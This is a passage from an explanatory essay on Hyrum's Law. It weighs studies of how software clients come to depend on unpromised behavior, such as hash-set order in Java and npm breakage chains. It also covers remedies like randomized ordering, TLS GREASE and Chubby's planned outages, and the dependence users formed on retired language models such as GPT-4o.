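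But a test is also a client, and it should fail when, and only when, the code is wrong. A test that fails because a set came out in a different order doesn't meet that standard, and neither does the one that Wright's team broke by editing a comment. So these are real dependencies, and developers seem to want to remove them. In a public collection of such tests that Ke and Marinov cite, open-source projects had accepted 1,264 fixes and rejected 99. The counts don't show what share of products would break for their users.

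That share could be lower than a quarter, for the reason just given, or higher, because NonDex misses many dependences. It checks only code that the project's tests run. Three random runs can also miss a dependence by chance. If a test relies on the order of two items, and each run is equally likely to keep or swap them, all three runs will keep the original order one time in eight. NonDex also varies only some methods of one library, mostly by changing the order of their results, so it doesn't detect when a program relies on how fast a method runs or on the text of an error message.

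### From one user to many

The formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the chance that at least one of *n* independent users depends on a behavior when each does so with probability *p*. Suppose that only one user in 10,000 does:

| Users | Chance that at least one depends on it | Average number who do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

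When *p* is small, the chance that no user depends on the behavior, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is close to *e*^(−*pn*), so it depends almost entirely on *pn*, the average number of dependent users. If programmers become ten times as careful, *p* falls to a tenth of its value, but a tenfold increase in users returns *pn* to its original value.

The measured rates are far higher than one in 10,000, although they cover a group of behaviors at once. In 2016, about 11% of the open-source projects had a test that depended on at least one of the 31 methods. At that rate, there is a 99% chance that at least one of forty independent projects has such a test. The Java Standard Library has many more than forty clients, so the law easily holds for hash order and the few other behaviors that programmers commonly run into.

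The model's weak point is its assumption that users act independently. Programmers copy from each other, as Wright saw at Google, and many clients reach a library through the same intermediate code. Suppose that 10,000 users fall into 100 groups of 100, and that everyone in a group has copied the same example. If one example in 10,000 relies on the behavior, there are only 100 independent chances of a dependency, and the probability that somebody depends on the behavior drops from 63% to 1%. The average number of dependent users is still one, but usually there are none and occasionally there are 100, whose programs all break at once if the behavior changes.

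Ke and Marinov's Maven projects have 19 modules on average. If each module independently had a 3.1% chance of containing a dependent test, roughly 45% of projects that size would contain at least one, but the actual share was 25%. For Gradle, the same calculation gives 37%, and the actual share was 21%. Part of the gap arises because projects vary in size, and small ones have fewer modules that could contain a dependent test. The rest probably arises because dependent tests cluster in some projects, whose modules share programmers, habits and code.

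Copying can also raise *p*. If the best-known example of using an interface relies on its order, nearly everyone who follows the example will too. Ke and Marinov traced failures in 14 projects to a single assumption in Gradle that the projects' own programmers had never made. A provider may therefore learn more about a change's risk from reading popular tutorials and wrappers than from counting users.

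### The word "all"

Some observable behaviors must have no client that depends on them, so the law's claim about *every* observable behavior can't be literally true. For example, a hash-based set returns its elements in some definite order, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words can form about 8 × 10^22 different sets of five. All the programs ever run have stored only a tiny fraction of those sets. If the provider changed the order for one set that nobody will ever store, the change could be detected by storing that set, but no client would fail. This is true even if a client assumes that the order of every set stays the same from one run to the next, because the client never stores the set that changed.

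More users would not make Hyrum's Law literally true either, because large parts of many interfaces seem to go unused. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies of changes that break clients. One study found that 87% of the methods offered by libraries on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries, are never used by other libraries. If nobody calls a method, nobody depends on the order of its results or the wording of its errors. The figure leaves out companies' private programs, so the true share of unused methods is presumably lower.

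Even a method that people use can allow uses they don't make of it. *Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov* (Monce, Couturou and colleagues, 2024) compares the uses that an interface permits with those that clients make. In one example, two elements of Java's list class permit five kinds of use. A program that creates a list and adds two numbers to it makes three of the five. The other two are building a new class on top of the list and replacing its method for adding items. They matter only to programmers who write such extensions, and the provider may never have intended to support either use. Monce and colleagues recommend finding such uses and forbidding the unwanted ones before anyone relies on them.

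NonDex gives similar evidence about behavior. Gyori and colleagues traced 74 failures to a single call each, and three of the 41 methods in the tool's 2016 version were responsible for all of them. They also dropped the built-in method for computing an object's hash code, which the original experiment had randomized, because varying it had exposed no bugs.

But a sample can easily miss rare dependence. Suppose again that one project in 10,000 depends on a behavior. A random sample of 200 projects would include no such project 98% of the time, although a million projects would include about a hundred. So a study that finds no projects depending on a behavior can't rule out that some do if the interface is very popular.

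A weaker, statistical version of the law still holds. In this version, the chance that somebody depends on an unpromised behavior grows with the number of users, and approaches certainty for any behavior that users have a realistic chance of encountering and finding useful. NonDex supports this well for the order of sets and fields. For most other kinds of behavior, including timing and error text, there are good anecdotes but no comparable counts.

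One can also read the law as a planning rule that providers should assume someone relies on any observable behavior they are about to change. The rule can be sound even if most behaviors have no dependents, because a release usually changes many behaviors. If a release changes 50 behaviors, and each has an independent 2% chance of having a dependent client, the release has a 64% chance of breaking at least one client. Providers also rarely know which behaviors are risky to change. Several studies in Chen and colleagues' review found that popular methods break about as often as unpopular ones. A likely explanation is that maintainers can't tell which of their methods are popular.

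As a planning rule, though, Hyrum's Law leaves out how much the breakage matters. A comment that breaks one badly written test and a reordered DNS answer that cuts off users across the internet both count as breakage. A provider who treated every possible dependence as a reason not to make a change could never fix anything.

### Breaking changes that reach no client

Providers often announce breaking changes through version numbers. Under *semantic versioning*, a version such as 4.2.1 has a major, a minor and a patch number. The provider raises the major number for changes that may break clients, the minor number for compatible additions and the patch number for compatible fixes. Clients can then let their tools install minor and patch releases automatically. A version that starts with 0 carries no guarantee. If the planning rule is right, no release is entirely safe, because even a patch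 changes some behavior.

*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) found less breakage on Maven Central. Of 119,879 Java library upgrades from 2005 to 2018, 83.4% followed semantic versioning. This convention allows breaking changes only in major releases, but 20.1% of minor and patch releases contained at least one. That share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

In a random sample of 15,701 cases, each pairing a client with an upgrade of a library it used, the upgrade would have broken the client in 1,237 cases, or 7.9%. The share was 5.0% for patch releases and 16.8% for versions starting with 0. Most clients were unaffected because they did not use the parts that had changed, but those that did were very likely to break.

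Ochoa and colleagues measured something other than what Hyrum's law describes, so their result conflicts with the law less than it first appears to. Their tool compares compiled code and finds changes that would stop a client from connecting to the library, such as a method that has disappeared or now takes a different type of data. The most common changes it found were removals, which mostly broke promises because the removed elements belonged to the published interface. The tool would not detect a change that affected only the order of a library's results.

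A low percentage of broken clients is also consistent with Hyrum's Law, which is about whether any client depends on a behavior, not how many do. If a change breaks 1% of a library's 1,000 clients, ten complain to the maintainer and the other 990 notice nothing.

Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, used tests to detect changes in the behavior of packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. They picked 384 client packages at random from about 410,000 that had tests and public source code. For each release of a client, they worked out which versions of other packages it would have received at the time. They installed those versions with a suitable version of the JavaScript runtime, and ran the client's tests whenever a package it relied on had changed.

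This gave them 3,230 releases to test, of which 1,276 failed. They examined every failure by hand and traced 450 of them, 13.9% of the tested releases, to a change in another package. Most of the other failures came from the client's own mistakes or from outside services that no longer existed. The 450 releases belonged to 45 clients, or 11.7% of the sample. Of the 1,909 packages that the clients used in their latest versions, 51 (2.6%) had caused a break. Minor and patch releases each introduced about 44% of the breaks, although neither should have introduced any.

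Some of these breaks look like pure cases of Hyrum's law. For example, a minor release of terser, a package that rewrites JavaScript code, began to put an extra pair of parentheses around certain functions. The parentheses don't change what the code does, but they broke a test in a client called assetgraph-builder, which compared the text of the output with an expected pattern. The client's developers changed the pattern to allow for the parentheses.

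Other breaks may have been ordinary contract violations, and Venturini and colleagues could not separate the two kinds. Few npm packages have a formal specification, so it is often impossible to tell whether a client used a package in an odd way or the package violated its contract. The 13.9% therefore includes both kinds, and the share due to Hyrum's Law is unknown. The figure also counts only failures that the clients' tests caught.

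### Dependence that no release reveals

Counts of real breakage also understate dependence because many clients never install the new version. Chen and colleagues review a study of the programming language Pharo in which interface changes could have affected 61% of client systems, but only 5% reacted. In a study of Java, the median share of clients affected was 2.54%. Chen and colleagues attribute such low numbers partly to clients not using the changed parts and partly to clients not upgrading. In another study they reviewed, clients ignored 69% of new releases.

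Putting off upgrades can make them more likely to break clients. One Java study in the review found that upgrading a library to its next version broke clients in 4.35% of cases, while upgrading straight to the latest version broke them in 11.58%. Under the counterfactual definition, a client that stays on an old version to avoid trouble depends on the old behavior as much as one that upgrades and fails.

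Providers can also hide dependence by not changing the behavior users rely on. Zhang and colleagues found 93 tests that relied on getDeclaredFields returning fields in source-code order. As long as Java keeps that order, a survey of real upgrades will show no breaks from it, however many tests would fail if it changed. Ke and Marinov confirmed exactly the same dependent tests under Java 17 and Java 21, probably because the methods in question had changed little between the two versions.

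Sometimes the provider does change such a behavior, which exposes the hidden dependence all at once. Many Java projects had tests that passed only when they ran in a particular order. Gyori and colleagues recall that when these projects moved from Java 6 to Java 7, the order changed and many tests failed, although the documentation of the order had not changed. A survey of breakage just before that upgrade would have missed the problem.

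### Changes in behavior are the hardest to detect

Java and npm researchers distinguish *syntactic* breaking changes, which alter the names and types in an interface, from behavioral ones, which leave those intact and change what the code does. Hyrum's law mostly concerns behavioral changes. A client can rely on a result, a delay or an error message that the documentation never mentions, but it is much harder to call a method without a published name. (It does happen. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4.8% of Maven clients use parts of a library that its developers have marked as internal.)

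Researchers have studied syntactic breaking changes more than behavioral ones. Of the 21 studies in the review that address the distinction, 18 cover syntactic changes and 9 cover behavioral ones. Yet in the one npm study that sorted breaking changes by type, 1,034 of 1,519 (68%) were behavioral. Ochoa and colleagues cite a Java study by Mostafa and colleagues in which 76.5% of releases contained a behavioral incompatibility, whereas Ochoa and colleagues' own tool found breaking changes in 22.0% of upgrades. Because the two samples differ, the gap only suggests that there are many breaking changes that comparing compiled code cannot reveal.

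Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of measurement. A program can list every method removed between two versions, but to find a change in behavior, somebody has to run the code in a situation where the change matters and check what it affects. The review describes a case from scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, where a new default setting raised one model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 without causing an error. A drop of the same size would not have caused an error either.

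A behavioral change may break a promise, so these figures don't directly measure dependence on unpromised behavior. The review's most relevant evidence concerns bug fixes, which sometimes make clients fail because they relied on the bug. Chen and colleagues take this as empirical confirmation of Hyrum's law. The failures do support the statistical version of the law, but they show only that clients depend on some bugs, and bug fixes were the least common reason for breaking changes in the studies that counted reasons.

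Even after a client has failed, the cause can be hard to find. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat program that organizes polls about which coffee shop to visit. It used lodash, a popular JavaScript library, to pick three random venues. After an upgrade from lodash 3 to lodash 4, the same call ignored the number three and returned a single venue. JavaScript allows extra arguments, so the program still ran, but it stored an empty list of venues and six tests failed. The error messages mentioned only the test file, not lodash.

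In a collection of 100 behavioral breaks from real Python and JavaScript projects, the median failing test used five different operations of the upgraded library, and the median list of differences between the old and new versions ran to 115,866 lines. In a study by Mostafa and colleagues, library developers had documented only 27.7% of the behavioral incompatibilities, and 18% of the resulting bugs in client programs remained unfixed.

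Good data on breaks caused by behavioral changes is still scarce. Chen and colleagues compared six earlier collections of failed upgrades and found confirmed behavioral cases in only one, which had 19. Estimating how often the law fails would also require knowing how often providers change their software's behavior without breaking anyone, which none of the collections can show.

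## How far the consequences of a change travel

A client that breaks may have clients of its own. Suppose a food newsletter copies the photograph from the grocer's front page every morning. When the new hash function puts banana first, the page shows no photograph, the newsletter goes out with a gap in it, and a sponsor that the provider of the set has never heard of asks for its money back.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

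The consequences of a change can be unbounded in several senses. They can be unbounded in *who* they affect, if nobody could list the affected parties before the change, in *kind*, if they range from a failed test to lost money or a person's distress, and in *size*, if the total harm has no fixed limit.

A change can have one of these properties without the others. If a change makes one test fail in each of a hundred thousand strangers' projects, nobody could have listed everyone affected, but the harm is small and all of one kind. A change to the software of a hospital's only scanner could badly hurt people, even though the hospital could name everyone it affects.

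The evidence is strongest on who a change affects. On the kinds of effects, there are individual cases but no counts, though a handful of different cases is enough to show that the effects are not all alike. The evidence on the size of the effects is weak. Most of the breaks that researchers have measured stay small, and any real network of programs is finite. But nobody can work out the maximum size from the contract, because it describes the interface and not what people have built on it.

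### A faulty check in Gradle

Gradle, the Java build tool, skips certain files by default and doesn't allow the list of those files to change during a build. To enforce this, it saves the list, fetches it again later and compares the two copies. If they differ, it stops with an error that attributes the problem to the user's code.

Ke and Marinov found that Gradle stored this list in a hash-based set but compared the copies position by position. If the set returned A, B, C the first time and B, A, C the second, the comparison would fail at the first position even though the entries were the same. In practice the set returned the same order both times, so the check worked.

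When NonDex shuffled the order, the check failed, and so did tests that started Gradle. Ke and Marinov inspected 626 flaky tests (tests that can pass or fail on the same code) that NonDex had flagged in 69 smaller Gradle projects. The check's assumption about order accounted for 109 of them, in 14 projects. Projects that write add-ons for Gradle could not avoid the faulty check because they have to start Gradle to test them.

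The programmers of those 14 projects could not have found the cause in their own code, because it was in Gradle. For 322 of the 626 tests, the wrong assumption was in code outside the project, and the project could avoid it only by giving up that code. Ke and Marinov corrected Gradle, and its developers accepted the change. Every project that moves to version 8.6 or later receives the correction, including projects that nobody tested.

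These failures occurred only under shuffling, so they show how far a change in the order of a set would have reached, not damage that anyone suffered. The 14 projects are a fifth of those inspected, but the share among Gradle's users in general may be much smaller.

### Breaks from packages the client never chose

Venturini and colleagues counted the packages between the client and the cause in each of the 64 cases where a new release of an npm package broke a client. In 27 cases the client used the changed package directly. There was one package in between in 30 cases, two in six cases, and three in one case. So in 37 cases (57.8%), the break came from a package that the client's programmers had not chosen and may not have known about.

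One reason is that clients depend on more packages indirectly than directly. Venturini and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which half of npm's client packages relied indirectly on at least 22 others, and a quarter on at least 95. The clients in their own sample had a median of nine direct providers. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that an indirect package is no more likely than a direct one to break a given client.

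The share is lower in Maven, where Chen and colleagues report that indirect packages accounted for 20.36% of the changes that stopped clients from compiling. Indirect packages were the most common single cause but not the majority, although the review at one point describes them as the majority in both collections. The two percentages are hard to compare because the npm study counted any failing test, including failures caused by changes in behavior that a compiler would not detect.

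In the same Maven study, 61.24% of clients called functions from a package that they had not declared as a dependency and received only because another package depended on it. Such a client can break when the other package removes that dependency, even if the other package works as well as before.

The cause can also be distant in time. In November 2015, a fix in the JavaScript package ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one of its functions returned. This did no harm at the time. In August 2018, a bug fix in another package, broccoli-plugin, added a stricter check that rejected that type of object. Together, the two changes stopped a third package, ember-cli-chartjs, from installing. Nobody could have listed this consequence in 2015, because the stricter check did not exist yet.

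The provider's list of dependents is also incomplete. A package collection can show which public packages declare a dependency, but not which private programs do, which behaviors any of them rely on, or who uses their results.

### A branching model

How large can a chain of failures become? Mathematicians describe such chains with a *branching process*. In the simplest version, one component breaks, and every broken component breaks *r* others on average. The first failure is expected to cause *r* more, those cause *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

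1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and the sum has no finite value in an unlimited network.

| *r* | Expected total of broken components | Chance that the first failure breaks nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 or more | No finite value | 37% or less |

The last column assumes that each component has many clients, each with a small and independent chance of breaking. It shows that the average is a poor guide to any one change. At *r* = 0.9 the expected total is 10, but about 40% of failures cause no others, and a few very long chains raise the average. Even at *r* = 1.5, about 42% of chains die out by themselves.

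The expected total damage is very sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to 1. Lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

Real software differs from the model. The component that changes first may have far more clients than the others. If it breaks 100 of them, and each of these starts a chain with *r* = 0.5, the expected number of broken clients is 200 in total. A provider like Cloudflare is closer to this case. *r* also varies along the chain. A basic library may have thousands of clients, while an application at the end of the chain is used only by people.

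A chain of failures inside a package network can't break more packages than the network contains, which for npm was 1,233,944 in April 2020. That limit is too high to be reassuring, and it doesn't count the people and equipment that rely on the packages.

The npm figures do not measure *r*. That would require starting from a change and counting everything it broke, whereas Venturini and colleagues started from clients and looked for the cause of each break. Still, only seven of their 64 breaks had travelled more than two steps, which fits a network where most chains soon end. The finding from Maven Central that most clients do not use the parts of a library that change also fits such a network.

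### What keeps the chains short

In the model, *r* is the number of clients a component has, times the share of them that install the change, times the share of those that then fail in a way their own clients notice. If a component has ten clients, half of them install the change, and 18% of those fail this way, then *r* is 10 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.9, and the expected total is 10. If only a quarter install it, *r* falls to 0.45 and the total to 1.8.

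A change reaches fewer clients when they use *pinning*, which means naming the exact version of a dependency they want. By default, npm also accepts later minor and patch releases, so clients can receive a change without deciding to upgrade. Pinning prevents this for direct dependencies. A *lock file*, which records the exact version of every package in a working installation, prevents it for indirect ones too. These defenses also stop security fixes from arriving automatically. Chen and colleagues found that developers mostly adopt them after something has broken.

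Tests reduce the share of packages that pass a failure on to their dependents. If a test fails in a package in the middle of a dependency chain, its developers can hold back their release, and the failure spreads no further along that chain. But this requires a test that exercises the affected code. In one study in the review, tests covered 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 21% of the calls to indirect ones. They caught 47% of the faults that the researchers planted in direct dependencies and 35% of those planted in indirect ones.

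Redundancy can also stop a chain of consequences. A shop that takes payments through two companies can keep selling if one of them fails. But the shop has to notice the failure before it can switch, and it won't notice a wrong answer that looks normal. The second company also doesn't help if the failure comes from a library that both companies use.

The remaining defense is to reverse the change before many clients have installed it. In the npm cases, the median time to repair was seven days for the package that had caused the break and four days for packages in the middle of the chain. When clients had to fix the problem themselves, the median was 134 days. Even a one-day delay can allow many downloads. When socket.io, a library for live communication between browsers and servers, replaced a list with another type of object, it broke karma, a program for running tests in browsers. People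 and automated systems downloaded karma about 146,000 times in the one day before the repair. Many of those downloads probably caused no trouble, but each could have included the broken combination.

A reversal also restores only the software. It can make a switch stop rebooting, but it does not return the sponsor to the newsletter.

### Lehman's three classes of program

The computer scientist Meir Lehman explained more generally why programs can't be separated from their surroundings. In 1980 he divided programs into three classes. Colyer's *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog summary of Lehman's paper, describes them in detail.

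An *S-program*, such as a sorting function, has a formal specification that defines what it must do. The programmer only has to satisfy that specification, and in theory can prove that the program does.

A *P-program* solves a real problem approximately. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) says the solution has to be an approximation even if the problem has a precise formulation. In chess, for instance, the rules are exact, but no computer can work through every possible game, so a chess program has to estimate which positions are good. People judge a P-program by how well it does and change it when they are dissatisfied.

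An *E-program* mechanizes a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models. Suppose the help desk from the sorting example installs software that serves urgent tickets first. Customers soon learn this and mark everything urgent. The designers then have to change the software to handle a situation it helped create.

Hyrum's law applies most obviously to E-programs, because people adapt to whatever the program does, and each adaptation may depend on that behavior. It also applies to P-programs. If a weather service's temperature forecasts are always one degree too low, a farmer's irrigation program may add a degree. When the service corrects its error, the irrigation program's temperatures will be one degree too high.

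Changing an S-program can also affect its clients, even though the specification settles whether the program is correct. The sorting function is an S-program, and the help desk came to rely on how it ordered tied tickets. A proof that the new sort satisfies its specification does not show that the help desk will be unaffected. An S-program would avoid this only if it had no clients, or if its specification fixed everything that they could observe and use, including how long they have to wait.

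Lehman claims in the same paper that one can always keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module can be written as an S-program, and then treat the modules as complete and correct for the time being. He may be right about how to write modules, but each specification covers only one module, and the connections between modules are, as Parnas said, the assumptions they make about each other. Lehman himself warned that an E-program can be "formally correct but useless", and thought that its detailed behavior in operation was what counted.

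Lehman's classification does not depend on his laws of software evolution. A reader commented under Colyer's summary that Lehman had very little data for those laws, which is a fair complaint.

### When the contract says almost nothing

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an extreme case of software whose contract leaves behavior unspecified. Providers usually document the format of requests and replies, the price and the limits on length. They don't promise which words will follow a given prompt, and could hardly do so, which means they don't guarantee nearly everything a client cares about, such as the accuracy, tone and layout of the answer. A programmer who adjusts a prompt until the answers look right has fitted it to one implementation.

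In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and asked for the code alone. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. An important reason was that the June version put formatting marks around the code, which help on a screen but cause errors if a program runs the answer without removing them. The drop therefore reflects formatting more than programming skill, but it was still a breaking change for clients that ran the answers unedited.

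On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. The chat window stayed the same, but the implementation behind it changed. The clients in this case were people, and within hours thousands of them were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with this hashtag on X. About 13% described practical dependence. One user had relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others had learned the model's quirks and built their work routines around them. About 27% of the posts described an emotional bond, and 6% described both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an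 option.

These percentages don't measure how common such dependence was among ChatGPT's users. The posts came from 381 accounts that used a protest hashtag, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate. But the posts do show a kind of effect that studies of failing tests would miss. Lai cites earlier research that found similar effects among users of Replika and Soulmate, two services that offered artificial companions. Replika's users reported grief when it removed romantic features, and some Soulmate users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere after it shut down.

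Hyrum's law does not explain every complaint about this change. Some customers objected to the terms of the service, arguing that they had paid for a choice of models. Lai found that posts about losing this choice were associated with demands for users' rights, so part of the anger concerned how OpenAI had made the change. The complaints about GPT-5's manner fit the law better, because no contract had described GPT-4o's manner.

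It is harder to say which behavior these users depended on. Many called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims, which no published study had measured as far as its authors knew, and concluded that the difference was not in empathy. If it is right, the users either reacted to some other difference or grieved for the model itself. People may be no better than programmers at identifying what they rely on.

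This dependence also affects the provider. One researcher quoted in the same paper warned that users can become attached to a model tuned to their emotions and oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours, recommends gradual rollouts, schedules announced in advance and a short period in which both models are available. OpenAI did announce a date the next time, saying in early 2026 that API access to GPT-4o would end in February.

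### Doesn't every act have endless consequences?

A shopkeeper who opens five minutes late changes who meets whom in the street, and the effects may last for generations. One could therefore object that Hyrum's law is merely the software case of something true of everything people do.

The premise may well be correct, but Hyrum's Law covers only effects that make clients fail at their own purpose. It also contradicts a belief that engineers have acted on, that a provider who keeps the contract will not break anyone's program. The shopkeeper's customers have no comparable document that is supposed to define how far the consequences of opening late extend.

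The narrower claim is also testable. Researchers shuffled the order of Java's sets, and if no tests had failed, that would have been evidence against it. But no experiment could add up everything that followed from a late opening.

For all anyone knows, the remote effects of the shopkeeper's delay are as likely to be good as bad, so they give no reason to open on time. An unexpected change to software, however, is more likely to harm the clients still running than to help them, because programmers have mostly repaired or abandoned any that did not work with the old behavior. There are exceptions, such as the new default in scikit-learn that made one model far more accurate.

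Changes to physical products can also cause failures downstream. A manufacturer who makes a cardboard box slightly thicker, while staying within the stated tolerance, may jam a customer's packing machine. But most machines can cope with a slightly thicker box, whereas a program may fail completely because one character changed. A software provider can also deliver the same change to millions of clients on the same day.

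## How engineers keep unpromised behavior free to change

A provider can't list everyone who depends on its software, but it can still make changes less risky. Hyrum's law applies when software has many users, clients can observe a behavior that the contract doesn't promise, and somebody depends on that behavior. Providers have found ways to address each of these conditions, and some avoid the problem by never changing the behavior.

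### Shuffling the order of a set

Programmers come to rely on the order of a set because it looks the same every time. If the order changed whenever the program started, a programmer who had relied on it to display a photograph on a grocer's front page would probably see the photograph go missing during testing, before any customer did.

*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a 2021 blog post, describes how two engineers, Kurt Kluever and Martin Buchholz, randomized the order in which HashMap returns its entries in Google's own version of Java. HashMap's documentation warns that the order may change over time, but in practice it stays the same for years until a major new version of Java changes it. Whoever upgrades a large company's code may then find thousands of places that relied on the old order. Asking the owners to fix their code would have helped only until the next upgrade, because programmers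 would have started relying on the new order. With a random order, Google still had to report the broken tests to the teams that owned them, but only once.

They modeled the design on Python's. When the program starts, it picks a random number, called a *seed*, that determines the order for that run. The next run uses a different seed. A programmer who is debugging can set the seed by hand to get the same order again. According to the post, Python offered this as an option from at least 2010 and turned it on by default in 2012, the year the first full version of Go shipped with random order.

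Because the seed stays fixed during a run, a program can still rely on getting the same order twice within it. Gradle's faulty check, which compared two copies of a list position by position, would probably have passed. NonDex caught the fault because it shuffles on every call. A random seed can also make a test that depends on order fail only some of the time, and a busy programmer may rerun the test until it passes.

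Clients can even depend on the randomness. Google's engineers report that some code uses hash-table order as an inefficient random-number generator. Suppose a second grocer notices that the front page features a different fruit after every restart, likes the effect and never builds a proper rotation. If the provider stopped shuffling, this shop would be stuck with one fruit. Shuffling has therefore replaced one dependence with another, but the provider can still change the hash function and the table's layout, as it wanted, without the second grocer noticing.

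Shuffling is easiest to introduce before an interface has clients. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers describes how a programmer, Johnathan Hartley, kept clients from relying on the order of the fields in an interface's replies. He did this only in new interfaces and did not change existing ones.

### GREASE

Internet engineers use a similar trick to keep parts of a protocol changeable. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, the browser first sends the server lists of the options it supports. The server picks from these lists and must ignore any option it doesn't recognize, so browsers can introduce new options before every server supports them.

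A server that rejects unknown options violates the standard but works as long as browsers send only old options. Its developers get no sign of the mistake, and thousands of copies may be in use by the time a new option appears. Engineers call this *ossification*. Adam Langley, who works on TLS, compared it to a hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door.

To remedy this, *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of meaningless values, sixteen for most of the lists, which browsers may mix in at random with the real options. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one fails right away, ideally while its developers are still testing it. The values are spread out to discourage developers from programming a server to skip only those.

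Too much randomness can hide the failures that GREASE is supposed to expose. Suppose a faulty server rejects half of all connections, depending on where the meaningless value is, and the browser automatically tries three times. Only one user in eight will then see an error. Benjamin therefore recommends keeping the choice fixed for a period such as one browser release, and never retrying with GREASE switched off. Python's fixed seed is a similar compromise.

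### How stiff TLS had become

When engineers tried to introduce TLS 1.3, they found that existing servers had made the protocol's version number hard to change. A browser is supposed to send the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version they share. For historical reasons TLS 1.2 has the number 3.3, so TLS 1.3 was to be 3.4. A server that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.2 should have replied with 3.3. Sullivan reports in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that in many measurements more than 3% of servers closed the connection instead. The designers left the version number at 3.3 permanently and put the real list of versions in a new extension, which most servers ignored, as they should.

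In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and more connections failed than expected. Between Chrome and Gmail, 7.7% failed with TLS 1.3 and 1.7% with TLS 1.2. Between Firefox and Cloudflare, the figures were 3.9% and 2.2%. In a later message to the TLS mailing list, Ekr reported increases ranging from almost nothing at Facebook to about 3.4 percentage points for Chrome. The companies had measured different groups of users with different methods, so there was no single failure rate.

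The cause was *middleboxes*, appliances that inspect traffic in offices and mobile networks. Developers had often tested them against observed traffic, and TLS had looked much the same for twenty years. TLS 1.3 left out a few fields that no longer served a purpose, but some middleboxes required them.

These numbers show why something like GREASE was needed, but not that it works. It was aimed at servers rather than middleboxes, and it can't exercise the old version number. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, Thomson and Pauly (2021) call the technique superficial because it only imitates the use of a mechanism. They accept that it has exposed some faults in TLS but consider it unproven elsewhere.

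A server can also ignore every meaningless value and still fail on a real one. Some printers failed when the draft of TLS 1.3 used extension number 40, because a software library in them had used the same number for a different purpose in an experiment. Ahmad (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility*, found that 0.02% of the servers behind websites failed whenever the browser's first message was too long for one packet. Such long messages used to be rare, but keys designed to resist quantum computers are large enough to make them common.

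For this reason, *Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability*, a working draft by Pardue and Pauly (2025), proposes varying ordinary behavior too. QUIC, a newer protocol that encrypts more of its own workings, sends data in numbered pieces that the receiver must be able to put back in order, so a sender could deliberately shuffle them. This may slow the connection, so the draft suggests doing it only some of the time.

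A more direct method is to hide the behavior with encryption, since a middlebox can't rely on a field it can't read. But the server at the other end has to read that field, and Thomson and Pauly note that a protocol's legitimate participants most often cause these problems. Hiding fields from outsiders therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

### Chubby's planned outages

Reliability can be an unpromised behavior too. Google's Chubby is a *lock service*, which programs on different machines use to agree on, for example, which of them is in charge. Several of its installations each served a few tens of thousands of clients at once (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). The worldwide installation failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not run without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and the public noticed.

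Google's engineers responded by taking Chubby down on purpose. If real failures haven't used up the downtime that its availability target permits in a quarter, they cause an outage themselves. A target of 99.95%, for example, allows about 66 minutes of downtime per quarter. Teams that have wrongly assumed Chubby will always be available soon find out, while the assumption is still new and easy to remove. O'Reilly's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from a book on how Google runs its services, also suggests slowing some requests down, or designing a system so that it isn't faster when few people are using it.

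Planned outages make the promise believable but cause some real disruption. They suit a provider whose clients are colleagues, who can be expected to fix their services rather than leave for a competitor. They also test only outages of the length the engineers choose, so a service that survives ten minutes without Chubby may still fail after two hours.

### Promising what clients already rely on

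A provider can also add the behavior to the contract instead of discouraging dependence on it. JUnit, a widely used framework for testing Java programs, originally did not specify the order in which tests ran. Programmers were supposed to make each test independent, but some tests passed only because an earlier one had set something up for them. When Java 7 changed the order, those tests failed. According to *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, JUnit's developers then specified an order that matched the old one, so users did not have to change their tests.

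JUnit's developers gave up the freedom to choose another default order later, such as one that runs the fastest tests first. The fixed order also didn't repair the faulty tests. One of them may still fail when a programmer runs it alone, and the fixed order makes anyone less likely to discover the problem before then.

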